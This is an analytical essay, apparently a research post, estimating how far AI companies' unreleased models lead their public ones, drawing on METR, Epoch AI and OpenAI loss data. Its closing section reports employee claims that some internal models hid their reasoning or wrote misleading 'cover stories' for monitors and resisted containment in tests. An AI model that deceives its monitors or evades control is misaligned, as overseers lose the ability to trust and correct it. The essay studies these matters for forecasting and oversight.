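Real models arrive in steps, but the formula treats progress as smooth. The company in the earlier example finishes a model every three months and releases it six weeks later. Suppose its models follow a trend that doubles every 3.6 months. Half the time, its best private and public models are the same, so the gap is 1. The other half, the private model is a full generation ahead and the gap is about 1.8. The formula gives 1.3, which is the right average (the geometric mean of 1 and 1.8), but the actual gap is never 1.3. Finding the gap in a particular week requires knowing where the company is in its release cycle.

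The choice of doubling time matters even more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision of its earlier measurements, gives a doubling time of 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With a six-month lag, these produce gaps of 1.9, 2.6 and 4.2, so someone could get a small or large estimate from the same report by choosing the starting year.

The estimated doubling time also depends on which tasks are used. When METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228, its estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the new tasks raised the measured time horizons of recent models and lowered those of older ones. GPT-5's measured time horizon rose by 55%, although the model had not changed.

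Uncertainty about individual models makes the formula hard to check by measuring a gap directly. In the same revision, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated time horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729, the upper end being 2.3 times the central estimate. A lag of 2.5 months should separate two models by a factor of only 1.6, so METR could test a private model and a public one and still be unable to tell from their time horizons which was better. Testing both on the same tasks would help, since some of the errors would cancel.

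There may also be no single D for the whole industry. The blogger nostalgebraist broke the ECI trend down by company in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, and took the lead. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, and then took the lead. The public frontier follows whichever company is ahead at the time, so its slope can be a poor guide to the rate of progress at the company whose hidden models one is trying to estimate.

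The most problematic assumption is that private progress continues at the speed outsiders have observed. Outsiders see private progress L months late, so they also learn of any change in its speed L months late. Such changes can be abrupt. According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's pretraining loss declined slowly and steadily for more than three years, then began falling seven times as fast in February 2026.

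If progress inside a company speeds up from a doubling time of D₁ to one of D₂, then u months later, as long as u is no more than L, the gap is

2^(u/D₂ + (L − u)/D₁)

Suppose the lag is six months and the doubling time falls from 7 months to 3.6. The gap starts at a factor of 1.8, grows to 2.4 after three months, and reaches 3.2 after six. During those six months the public models keep improving at the old rate, so an outsider who applies the formula to them will still get 1.8. This is the best theoretical reason to worry that the hidden part is larger than it looks, and it can happen without any company becoming more secretive.

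The same delay can also conceal a slowdown. If private progress stopped altogether, the company could keep releasing better models for another six months from what it had already built. The public trend would stay the same while the gap shrank from 3.2 to 1.8 after three months and to zero after six. When the last of those models came out, observers would still infer a large hidden lead from the public record, although the company would no longer have one.

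## How long models stay internal before release, and why

Estimating the capability gap requires a figure for the release lag, which is hard to calculate because companies announce the day a model goes on sale but usually not the day it finished training. The table covers cases where the training date came from a company document, an executive's remark or a leak.

| Model | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
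|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI finishes training, August 2022 | Public release, March 14, 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | Press reports on Q*, the project behind it, November 2023 | Release of o1-preview, September 12, 2024 | About 10 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic trains it, roughly January to April 2024 | Public release, June 20, 2024 | 2 to 5 months |
| o3 | OpenAI announces it, December 20, 2024 | Public release, April 16, 2025 | Almost 4 months |
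| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff get an early version, February 24, 2026 | Anthropic publishes test results, April 7, 2026 | 6 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The same | Public release of the comparable Claude Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | 15 weeks |

An average of these lags would mean little because they start at different events. The o3 lag starts when the public already knew about the model, while the o1 lag may start before anything resembling o1 existed.

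### GPT-4 and o1

GPT-4's internal period has the best-documented starting date. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* dates the end of training to August 2022. OpenAI had therefore had GPT-4 for about three months when it launched ChatGPT that November with the weaker GPT-3.5, and anyone who took ChatGPT to be the best AI that existed was a model generation behind.

However, OpenAI kept changing the model between August and its public release in March. In August it started recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to look for harmful or unreliable behaviour. They found the base model hard to use, so the system card mostly describes an early version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. OpenAI then trained the model further to be helpful and harmless, and was still running adversarial tests on the launch version on March 10, four days before release. The seven-month lag therefore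 applies to the underlying pretrained model. The lag was shorter for a version that ordinary customers would have wanted to use, but nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much.

Buck counts ten months of secrecy for o1, starting in November 2023, when Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had warned the board about a breakthrough on a secret project named Q*. Hetzner (2023) recounted that report in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*. By July 2024 the project had been renamed Strawberry. A Reuters story in TechCentral that month cited two people who had seen demonstrations earlier in the year in which Q* answered science and math questions that no commercial model could. OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, and Business Day's *OpenAI launches new AI models with ‘advanced reasoning abilities’* (2024) traced it back to Q*.

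The ten-month estimate could be too short or too long. The project must have existed before reporters heard about it, which would make the lag longer. But in November 2023 it was a promising research result, and OpenAI may have needed most of the following year to turn it into o1. The lag is two to eight months if measured from the demonstrations instead, and more than a year if measured from November 2023 to the release of the full version of o1 in December 2024.

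The secrecy was also imperfect. By July 2024, newspapers had reported the project's name and purpose. Another source told Reuters that OpenAI had an internal system that scored over 90% on MATH, a set of championship mathematics problems. StratNews Global reported that Reuters couldn't determine whether this system was Strawberry. OpenAI's spokesperson did not directly answer questions about Strawberry, so outsiders had a fairly accurate rumour but no way to verify it.

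### Later cases

The training date for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from an aside in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. While arguing that a cheap Chinese model was less impressive than it looked, he mentioned that Sonnet's training was "conducted 9-12 months ago". Willison calculated that this means roughly January to April 2024, two to five months before the June release. But Anthropic released an upgraded model under the same name on October 22, and Amodei didn't specify which version he meant. If he meant the October version, the lag would be six to nine months. He also didn't specify whether "training" included the later stages or only pretraining.

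OpenAI announced o3's results 117 days before it released the model, so in between, the public knew the results but could not use the model. The total lag was longer, since OpenAI must have had the model for some time before announcing it.

Cases like these are skewed toward famous models, because people look for their dates, and a model that a company holds back for a long time has more time to leak and become famous. Ordinary releases are less well documented. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used an AI to do most of the research on how long outside testers had each model before release, and had to leave out many models because nobody had disclosed the duration. On the other hand, a table of completed lags can't include models that never come out. Google DeepMind published its AI Co-Mathematician on May 8, 2026, and Epoch AI's data, which run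 to mid-June, still list it as unreleased.

The lags seem to have become shorter. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, yet the public had something comparable within 15 weeks, half the time GPT-4 took. But progress also sped up, so companies could halve the wait without giving the public a better view of the frontier. By the earlier formula, a seven-month lag at the old doubling time of seven months gives a 2x gap, and a 15-week lag at the current doubling time of 3.6 months gives a 1.9x gap.

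### What people close to the companies have estimated

In 2024, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Fortune that the models in the labs were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free (quoted in Willison, July 9, 2024). The Decoder took this to imply that OpenAI's public models were unlikely to improve much in the near future.

OpenAI released o1-preview two months later. In Epoch AI's data, it has an ECI score of 136, about 7 points above GPT-4o, the model free ChatGPT users had that summer. The full o1 reached 143 in December. Epoch AI has described a 7-point gap as similar to the one between o3 and GPT-5.

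Murati may have had ordinary conversation in mind, where reasoning models were less of an improvement, and "not that far" is vague enough to fit almost any outcome. But Reuters' sources had seen the Q* demonstrations around that time or earlier, so anyone who treated her statement as a forecast would have missed the most important new training method of the year. She was also an executive talking about only her own company and explaining its strategy of getting the public used to AI gradually, so her statement is no evidence about what unreleased models companies have in 2026.

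The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, offers a less reassuring guess. Its post *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* estimates that a frontier capability typically exists for about three to nine months before it is announced. The author had kept the post in draft for a year, so the guess is probably based in good part on GPT-4 and o1, which both fit it reasonably well.

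Buck's 2026 estimate of 2.5 months measures the value of inside information, not how long models stay internal. Buck compares a crystal ball that reveals everything Buck would otherwise find out over the next n months, including rumours, with a job at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic that gives access to private information. The estimate is the n at which the two would be equally useful for making AI go well.

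Buck arrived at 2.5 by judgement, after considering what employees know about safety, capabilities and algorithms. Safety counted most because employees know how companies train a model's character, which problems come up and how colleagues react to evidence of them, and little of this becomes public. Capabilities counted less, and Buck doubts that employees now learn about them much faster than outsiders do. Algorithms counted least because few of the secret ones have mattered for safety.

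So an employee could know about a remarkable model half a year early and the answer could still be 2.5 months, if that knowledge didn't help much with safety. The figure also depends on how much the person already knows. Buck talks to company staff all the time and hears gossip about one company from friends at another, so the same job would be worth more months to somebody who only reads the news. And an employee learns the secrets of one company, while a crystal ball covers all of them. It would therefore be a mistake to read 2.5 months as the age of the best unreleased model, though people understandably want to because hardly anyone else has offered a number.

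### Reasons to release and reasons to wait

Buck attributes the shorter lags mainly to competition. OpenAI could keep GPT-4 internal for seven months because nobody else had anything similar, and it "probably can't afford" to do that with a leading model now.

We can turn this into a rough limit. Suppose the leading company is X months ahead of its nearest rival, and the rival releases its models R months after building them. The public then gets the capability after at most X + R months, whatever the leader does. A leader that waits longer loses sales to the rival and no longer has a secret. With a lead of seven weeks and a rival that needs six weeks of testing, the limit is three months. In GPT-4's case it was much longer. No public model beat GPT-4 on the ECI until Claude 3 Opus, in February 2024, 18 months after GPT-4 finished training. OpenAI released it well before competition would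 have forced it to. (The limit fails if the rival also decides to keep its model private, which is a real possibility for anything dangerous.)

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 forum post about whether a company could automate its research in secret, gives other reasons why companies release products instead of building in secret. Investors care a lot about revenue and user numbers, and a secret product can't have 100 million users. Talented researchers can get a good salary almost anywhere and like to work on something that people have heard of. Some founders also enjoy releasing products, and the post names Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg as examples.

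Testing is the most visible reason to delay a release, but it is hard to separate from ordinary product work. OpenAI, for example, was making GPT-4 safer and more useful while it was testing the model. Some models are simply unfinished. Amodei writes that companies use part of their computing power to train larger models that aren't ready yet, or that "needed more than one try to get right". A model can also be too expensive to serve, as GPT-4.5 seems to have been.

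Fear of copying is harder to assess from outside. A competitor that can query a model can train its own model on the answers, and Buck thinks the developers of open-weight models have probably done this to a substantial extent. If so, every release helps companies that are behind. Selling a finished product, such as a research assistant or a coding agent, gives away less than selling direct access to the model, and Buck expects companies to shift toward such products anyway because they have higher margins. A state could also catch up quickly by stealing a model that can speed up AI research, if it had enough chips to run it, so a company might restrict access to such a model and keep quiet about what it can do.

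These pressures affect some abilities more than others. A model that is cheap to run and pleasant to talk to earns money only if the public can use it, but one that is expensive to run and good at designing training experiments may earn its owner more if kept internal, as the AI Frontiers essay argued. A short delay before release for chatbots is therefore poor evidence of a short delay for research ability, which matters most for what companies will have next year.

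### How long a lead and a method last

If the lead over rivals limits the release lag, then it matters how long leads last. Epoch AI tracked which public model had the highest ECI score at each date. GPT-4 held the top position for 352 days. The 17 models that took the lead after it, through June 2026, held it for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest stay was o1's, at 98 days.

The seven-week figure somewhat overstates how quickly companies overtake each other, because a company often overtakes its own model. OpenAI's o1, for example, replaced the company's own o1-mini, which had led for 96 days. Together the two models kept OpenAI in the lead for 194 days, until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook o1 in March 2025. Epoch AI also counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant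 changes. A company that introduces an important method may therefore stay ahead for about six months, even though the typical model is overtaken within two.

The method behind a model can also stay secret, and o1 is again the best example. For at least ten months before o1's release, only OpenAI had the method of training models to reason at length before answering. This was partly luck. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the method. The secret was valuable while nobody outside OpenAI knew that the approach worked. The release of o1-preview showed customers that it did, and 130 days later the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. R1 scored 140 on the ECI, above o1-preview and below the full o1. Amodei, who had a commercial interest in playing R1 down, called it essentially a replication of o1 and thought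 it had probably been very cheap to make from a good pretrained model.

Open-weight models give a broader check, since whoever publishes one has evidently mastered methods good enough to produce it. The results depend on what one tests:

- On the ECI, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in October 2025. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found four months for the period since January 2026, and compare the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.
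- On hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026. UK AISI had found four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for earlier open models.
- On 17 selected benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found four to six months for tests with public questions but eight to ten for tests with private ones.

The results on private questions deserve more weight, because developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. So half a year or more is a better guess than three months for general ability. Epoch AI's comparison by country also supports the longer guess. Since 2023, Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

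None of this measures secrecy directly. Developers of open models usually have less computing power and worse data, so they would be behind even if they knew every method, which makes methods look better protected than they are. Copying has the opposite effect. A developer can match some of a better model's results by training on its answers, without knowing how its makers achieved them. Buck notes that the capability gap then understates how far behind the developer's algorithms are.

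All these figures also compare public models with each other. DeepSeek released V3, the base for R1, about six months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out. Amodei compared training dates instead and concluded that DeepSeek had come close to American models 7 to 10 months older. To estimate how far an open model trails a leading company's internal models, one has to add the release lag to the published figure.

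The secrets that companies keep best may be small ones. According to Amodei, every frontier company regularly finds ways to get the same result with less computing power. Most of these save a factor of about 1.2, some a factor of 2, and very rarely one saves a factor of 10. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that such savings added up to about a factor of 4 per year. At that rate, a secret that saves a factor of m is worth

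12 · log(m) / log(4) months

of normal progress in efficiency. A saving of 1.2 is worth about seven weeks, a saving of 2 six months, and a saving of 10 about 20 months. But competitors have their own secrets, and only the difference between the two collections puts anyone ahead. A tenfold saving that a single company kept for years would be good support for the size claim. Since open developers with fewer chips stay within a year of the public frontier, it seems unlikely that any company has managed this and built it into the models it sells. A company could still be saving its newest method for a model that nobody outside has seen.

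### Would automated research make the lag longer?

The case for short lags depends heavily on competition, so anything that frees a company from competition could bring long lags back. Several writers expect automated AI research to do this.

The case for longer delays starts with a company that builds AI good enough to do much of its researchers' work. The company cares more about using this AI to build better AI than about selling it. Research speeds up and the company pulls ahead. Buck points out that a company confident of its lead has less reason to release anything, so the gap between its public products and its internal systems could grow. The company's leaders may then come to prefer secrecy. The AI Futures Project expects them to fear a public backlash, rivals who would race harder, and a government that might shut them down. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* adds that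 they might fear nationalisation, or that the government might also want secrecy, for military reasons.

Faster research would widen the capability gap even if the release lag stayed constant, as the earlier formula implies. For the lag itself to grow, much more would have to go right for the company, and people have raised several objections to the claim that it will.

One objection to the idea that a company could keep such progress secret is that employees leak. Hundreds of people at a large company would notice that research had sped up enormously, and Q* reached the press when it was still an early result. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* replies that the workforce would no longer be mostly human. A company can record everything an AI worker does, erase its memory and keep it from leaving the building. A few senior researchers could direct thousands of such workers, while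 the company moved junior staff to other teams to avoid a noticeable wave of departures. An employee who spoke up might not be believed, since people post excited claims about AI every week. A commenter on the post suggested that a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs of the model doing research or internal papers.

This reply works for a company that has already automated nearly everything, but it works badly for the period before that, when AI makes research faster but the company still needs most of its staff, who can see what is happening. Google DeepMind was still in that position in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

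Raising money is another obstacle, because a company has to persuade investors to pay for research whose results it won't show. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* mainly estimates the cost at $10 billion to $100 billion, but the figure is very uncertain, and the full range runs from $70 million to $2 trillion. Private investors have funded projects of this size before. The post cites a $54 billion gas project in Australia and the $40 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2025. A company could also fund the research by continuing to sell weaker models, or by charging a few trading firms high prices for access to a better one. The need for money therefore makes it hard to run a secret company, but a well-known company with good revenue can still have a secret model.

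The same distinction applies to data centres. They are visible from space, and Amodei, writing about chip smuggling, observed that one can hide $1 billion of economic activity but hardly $10 billion. Satellite pictures set an upper limit on a company's computing power but don't show how the company uses it, because a data centre that serves customers looks just like one that runs internal research agents. An analyst could compare a company's total capacity with what its customers plausibly use and look for an unexplained surplus. That would require knowing how much computing power each public model needs, and the company could hide the surplus by serving small, efficient models.

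Secrecy might also fail for a technical reason. If the best training method turns out to be learning from millions of customer conversations, a company would have to release something close to its best model in order to build it. The AI Futures Project considers this unlikely in the next few years but would welcome it.

Another commenter on the forum post doubted that one company would pull far ahead, because slightly worse models are often cheap and good enough, which limits the value of a little extra intelligence. The commenter also thought the evidence so far was against secrecy. The short leads in Epoch AI's data support this, at least up to mid-2026. The post itself accepts that companies rarely have internal models much better than their public ones, and calls a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

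Even within Google DeepMind, people disagree about whether recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, has started. In the October report that Decrypt covered, the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 29, 2026) reported an interview in which the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

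Both statements could be true. AI could be doing a large share of the work while progress stays on its old trend, if each further gain takes more work than the last. Something may also have changed between the two dates. But the report is better evidence about the period it covers, because it used an index and a count of code changes, while Kavukcuoglu gave a general impression in an interview. Neither suggests that Google DeepMind is holding its models back for longer, and Kavukcuoglu was explaining why releases had become faster.

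### What California makes companies report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the few laws that apply to AI models before release. It requires large frontier developers to send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, though a developer can propose another reasonable schedule.

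The duty covers only risk, so a company doesn't have to report when it finished training a model, how the model scores on benchmarks, or how much it speeds up the company's researchers. Some of this may appear in a risk assessment, but the summary goes to a state office, and the law exempts it from public records requests. SB 53 could therefore give a few officials early warning of a dangerous internal model, but it wouldn't directly help forecasters estimate release lags.

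The AI Futures Project wants rules that would close this gap. Once a company's models passed a set score on certain benchmarks, it would have to publish its best internal results on every capability of interest and keep them up to date. It would also have to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it still used internally. The project accepts that competitors and hostile states would learn some things sooner, but thinks the most capable foreign governments would find out anyway. Publishing the scores alone would be much easier than giving outsiders access to the models, and would still replace most of the guesswork about release lags with dates.

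## Measurements and testimony on the gap in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and METR published a good deal about unreleased models in 2026, and employees told reporters more. Some unreleased models also produced results that outsiders could see, such as a proof of a famous theorem. This evidence can bear on a model's peak ability (the hardest thing it has done), its general ability, or the size of the capability gap. Strong evidence of one is often weak evidence of the others. For example, a great proof is strong evidence of peak ability but weak evidence of a gap, because a public model might have found the same proof with the same help.

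### OpenAI's loss data

The most precise evidence is the pretraining loss OpenAI published in November. Raschka (2026) called it "great and rare transparency" in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. OpenAI's chart runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, and also includes one internal model.

A summary of the announcement, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), gives some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. In terms of probability, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token 37% on average, GPT-4 gave it 40%, and the mathematics model 47%. (These are geometric averages, e raised to minus the loss.)

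Seven percentage points doesn't look like the difference between GPT-4 and a model that does original mathematics. Nobody knows how to predict a model's abilities from its loss. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". So even if we knew a hidden model's exact loss, we couldn't tell what it can do at its best.

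Cotra and Denain fitted two joined straight lines to the losses of the released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. OpenAI now makes what used to be a year's progress in about seven weeks. Under standard scaling laws, we would expect progress to slow, because each further reduction in loss normally takes a larger increase in computing power than the last.

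The break would widen the capability gap even if OpenAI's release policy hasn't changed. If the company releases each model 2.5 months after training it, its private lead, measured in loss, would have been about 0.005 in 2025 and would be about 0.033 now.

The internal model on the chart confirms the existence claim for OpenAI. The company reported a base model with a lower loss than any model it had released, and Mowshowitz describes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and this model. Cotra and Denain plotted models by release date, so their plots couldn't include unreleased ones.

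The number of months that gap on the chart represents depends almost entirely on which rate one uses. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the 2026 rate and almost three years at the old one. The internal model's lead could likewise amount to months or years. Because the loss depends only on pretraining, it also doesn't show whether OpenAI had turned this base model into anything useful by November.

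### How solid is the break?

Cotra and Denain had at most 13 data points, so the steepness depends on how one draws the lines. METR has since widened its estimate to between four and ten times the old rate, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its set of held-out text is small.

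OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected the losses for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code as well as before has the same total loss spread over fewer tokens, so its loss per token rises from 0.91 to 0.91/0.95, or about 0.96. That increase is larger than two years of improvement at the old rate. An uncorrected change could therefore make progress from 2023 to 2025 look slower than it was, though it wouldn't explain why the loss fell so quickly in 2026.

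Plotting by release date can also exaggerate a speed-up. Suppose OpenAI finishes two base models eight months apart, but releases the first after five months and the second after two. The release dates are then only five months apart, and progress looks 1.6 times as fast as it was. Release lags seem to have shortened, which may explain some of the break, but only a very odd pattern of delays would produce a factor of seven.

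### Two years of pretraining trouble

Even if the break is real, it may not mean that OpenAI has found a much faster way to improve. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong user argues that the company fixed its pretraining after two bad years and then caught up.

gw considers it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, close to the break in METR's chart, the company had a new model codenamed Spud. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI also had much more computing power than it had managed to use for pretraining, so after fixing the problems it could train several larger models in quick succession. gw puts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. The largest training runs take three or four months by outside estimates, so there was enough time.

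gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, only that it is the ordinary explanation that others have to beat, and that METR should have included it. The similar losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 give it some support. But GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, had about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5, according to Mowshowitz. So OpenAI could already train a base model of that quality by then, but probably found it too expensive to keep selling. Part of the flat stretch before 2026 reflects the models OpenAI chose to sell.

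On gw's account, the loss should soon start falling more slowly because the backlog will run out, whereas a lasting improvement in OpenAI's research would keep it falling at the new rate. The next few base models should make it easier to tell which explanation is right.

If gw is right, the episode also counts against a simple version of the iceberg argument. For two years, OpenAI was privately having difficulty with its most important training stage. Anyone who assumed it was hiding much stronger base models would have been wrong, although it was hiding real progress on reasoning models.

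### Why the capability indices show no break

Test scores did not speed up on either the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or METR's own counterpart, the METR Capability Index, though one would expect them to if base models had suddenly begun improving seven times as fast. Release delays can't explain this discrepancy, because Cotra and Denain's fitted line, like the two indices, covers only released models.

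On December 5, three METR researchers suggested an explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in the quality of the base model and in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason at length before answering. Better use of tokens can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. The mix of these strengths in OpenAI's models has varied over time, and both indices let models use as many tokens as are helpful.

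Suppose an index gains 10 points one year from better use of tokens and 5 from better base models. The next year it gains 5 from better use of tokens and 10 from better base models. The index rises in a straight line, by 15 points each year, even though the contribution from pretraining doubles.

METR presents this as a possible explanation in a research note that has had less review than its reports. The explanation can be tested, because if it is right, models should show faster progress in 2026 on a test that makes them answer immediately, without written reasoning. The break in the loss would then reflect a change in where OpenAI's progress came from, and the capability gap could have grown much less than the loss curve suggests.

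An index built from benchmarks may tend towards a straight line whatever the underlying progress looks like. dprkay points out that people design new benchmarks in response to what models can already do, and companies train models in response to benchmarks.

### Anthropic's curve, and what loss misses

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4, four days after Mowshowitz called on the company to follow OpenAI's example. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but METR finds the change less clear than at OpenAI. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That fits gw's account, since a company without pretraining trouble would have no backlog to clear.

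The two companies measured loss on different text, so the curves can't show which has the better base model, let alone the larger private lead.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but adds that large-scale reinforcement learning produced big gains in capability with almost no change in loss. For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives GPT-4o a capability score of 127 and o3 a score of 149, although their losses were about the same. That 22-point gap is larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the ECI. An outsider who saw only the losses would have thought that o3 was no better than GPT-4o.

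Loss can show that a company is ahead in pretraining, but a flat loss curve is poor evidence that the company has nothing new. Drawing that conclusion would have been a serious error in 2024, when the most important thing OpenAI was hiding was the training method behind o1. Publishing every base model's loss on the day pretraining ended would not have revealed it.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress does not show up as lower loss. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models have the same loss, ECI scores rose over time 52% as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or a mixture. So roughly half of the progress would have happened without any improvement in loss.

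Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed companies, which may use their computing power quite differently. The share could also change if companies agreed to limit pretraining loss, as Pachocki has proposed. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that such a limit would give companies an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning. The published number would then reflect less of what they were doing.

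### METR's chart of Anthropic's models

METR's report on Anthropic comes closer to measuring general ability, because its main chart uses a variant of the ECI rather than loss. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees on the assessment for eleven weeks, ending in late October. They interviewed Anthropic's staff about 15 times and studied the company's own figures on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

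METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The chart showed 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate dropped to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR said the difference might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the starting point.

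AP (2026) reported the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before. Estimating the gap from that speed also requires knowing the release lag. A lag of 2.5 months means a gap of about 6 points at the chart's recent rate of 29 points a year, or about 3 points at the older rate.

nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 is visible in the ordinary ECI, without internal models or Anthropic's own index. In this case, the private data mostly confirmed a trend that outsiders could have found in public scores. This is encouraging for anyone inferring private progress from public models, but it is only one case.

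dprkay's figure of three weeks also comes from this chart, but it doesn't measure the capability gap. The unreleased models behind it, labelled Model 2 and Model 3 Early, are probably just other versions of public models, so the figure doesn't compare Anthropic's best private model with its best public one. Another unreleased model on the chart, Model 4, scored so well that dprkay assumes it belongs to the Mythos line, Anthropic's strongest. A comparison of Model 4 with the best model the public could use at the time would be much more relevant, though the uncertainty on every score is large.

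The redacted parts of the report may contain useful numbers, but they probably don't contain a clear result that settles the question. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that Anthropic's researchers were as uncertain as METR about how to put it together.

### How useful the models are inside the companies

METR also guessed that AI caused most of Anthropic's current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It called the guess substantially uncertain and thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025. If the guess is right, it is good evidence of general ability, because research involves planning, coding, debugging and judging results, and a model that was only good at tests wouldn't speed it up much.

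nostalgebraist doubts the AI explanation more strongly. OpenAI's models had a similar speed-up in 2024, when coding agents weren't good enough to have caused it. Anthropic's could be the same thing arriving later, as the company expanded its use of reinforcement learning on reasoning models. Hiring may also have contributed. dprkay counted 11 researchers quoted in METR's report, of whom one named hiring as the biggest factor and another as one of the two biggest.

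METR said it was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause. dprkay still sees what looks like a jump at Mythos Preview, which was much better than Anthropic's smaller models. Allowing for both a jump at Mythos and a change in slope gave a speed-up of 1.63 times, less than METR's 1.9. The distinction matters for forecasts because a jump from a new, stronger line of models happens once, while a steeper slope keeps widening the gap for any fixed release lag.

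Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, drew a much more dramatic conclusion from METR's report. He wrote that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, and stressed that METR had found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. But a steep trend doesn't imply that private models are far ahead today. The extrapolation also assumes that AI's share of the acceleration, the most uncertain part of the report, keeps growing.

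The effect looks smaller in data on ordinary work inside the companies than it does on benchmarks. According to Naam, the time horizon on OpenAI staff's own tasks was far shorter than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted, and it grew much more slowly from June to October. Part of the discrepancy arises because staff tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, which would affect public models just as much. Even so, a private model with a large lead on benchmarks may have a much smaller lead at the work its owner most wants done.

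### What employees told Axios

The strongest claims about the gap come from testimony rather than measurements. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, draws on conversations with more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely.

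The sources described rapid advances in reasoning across mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research. They also said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

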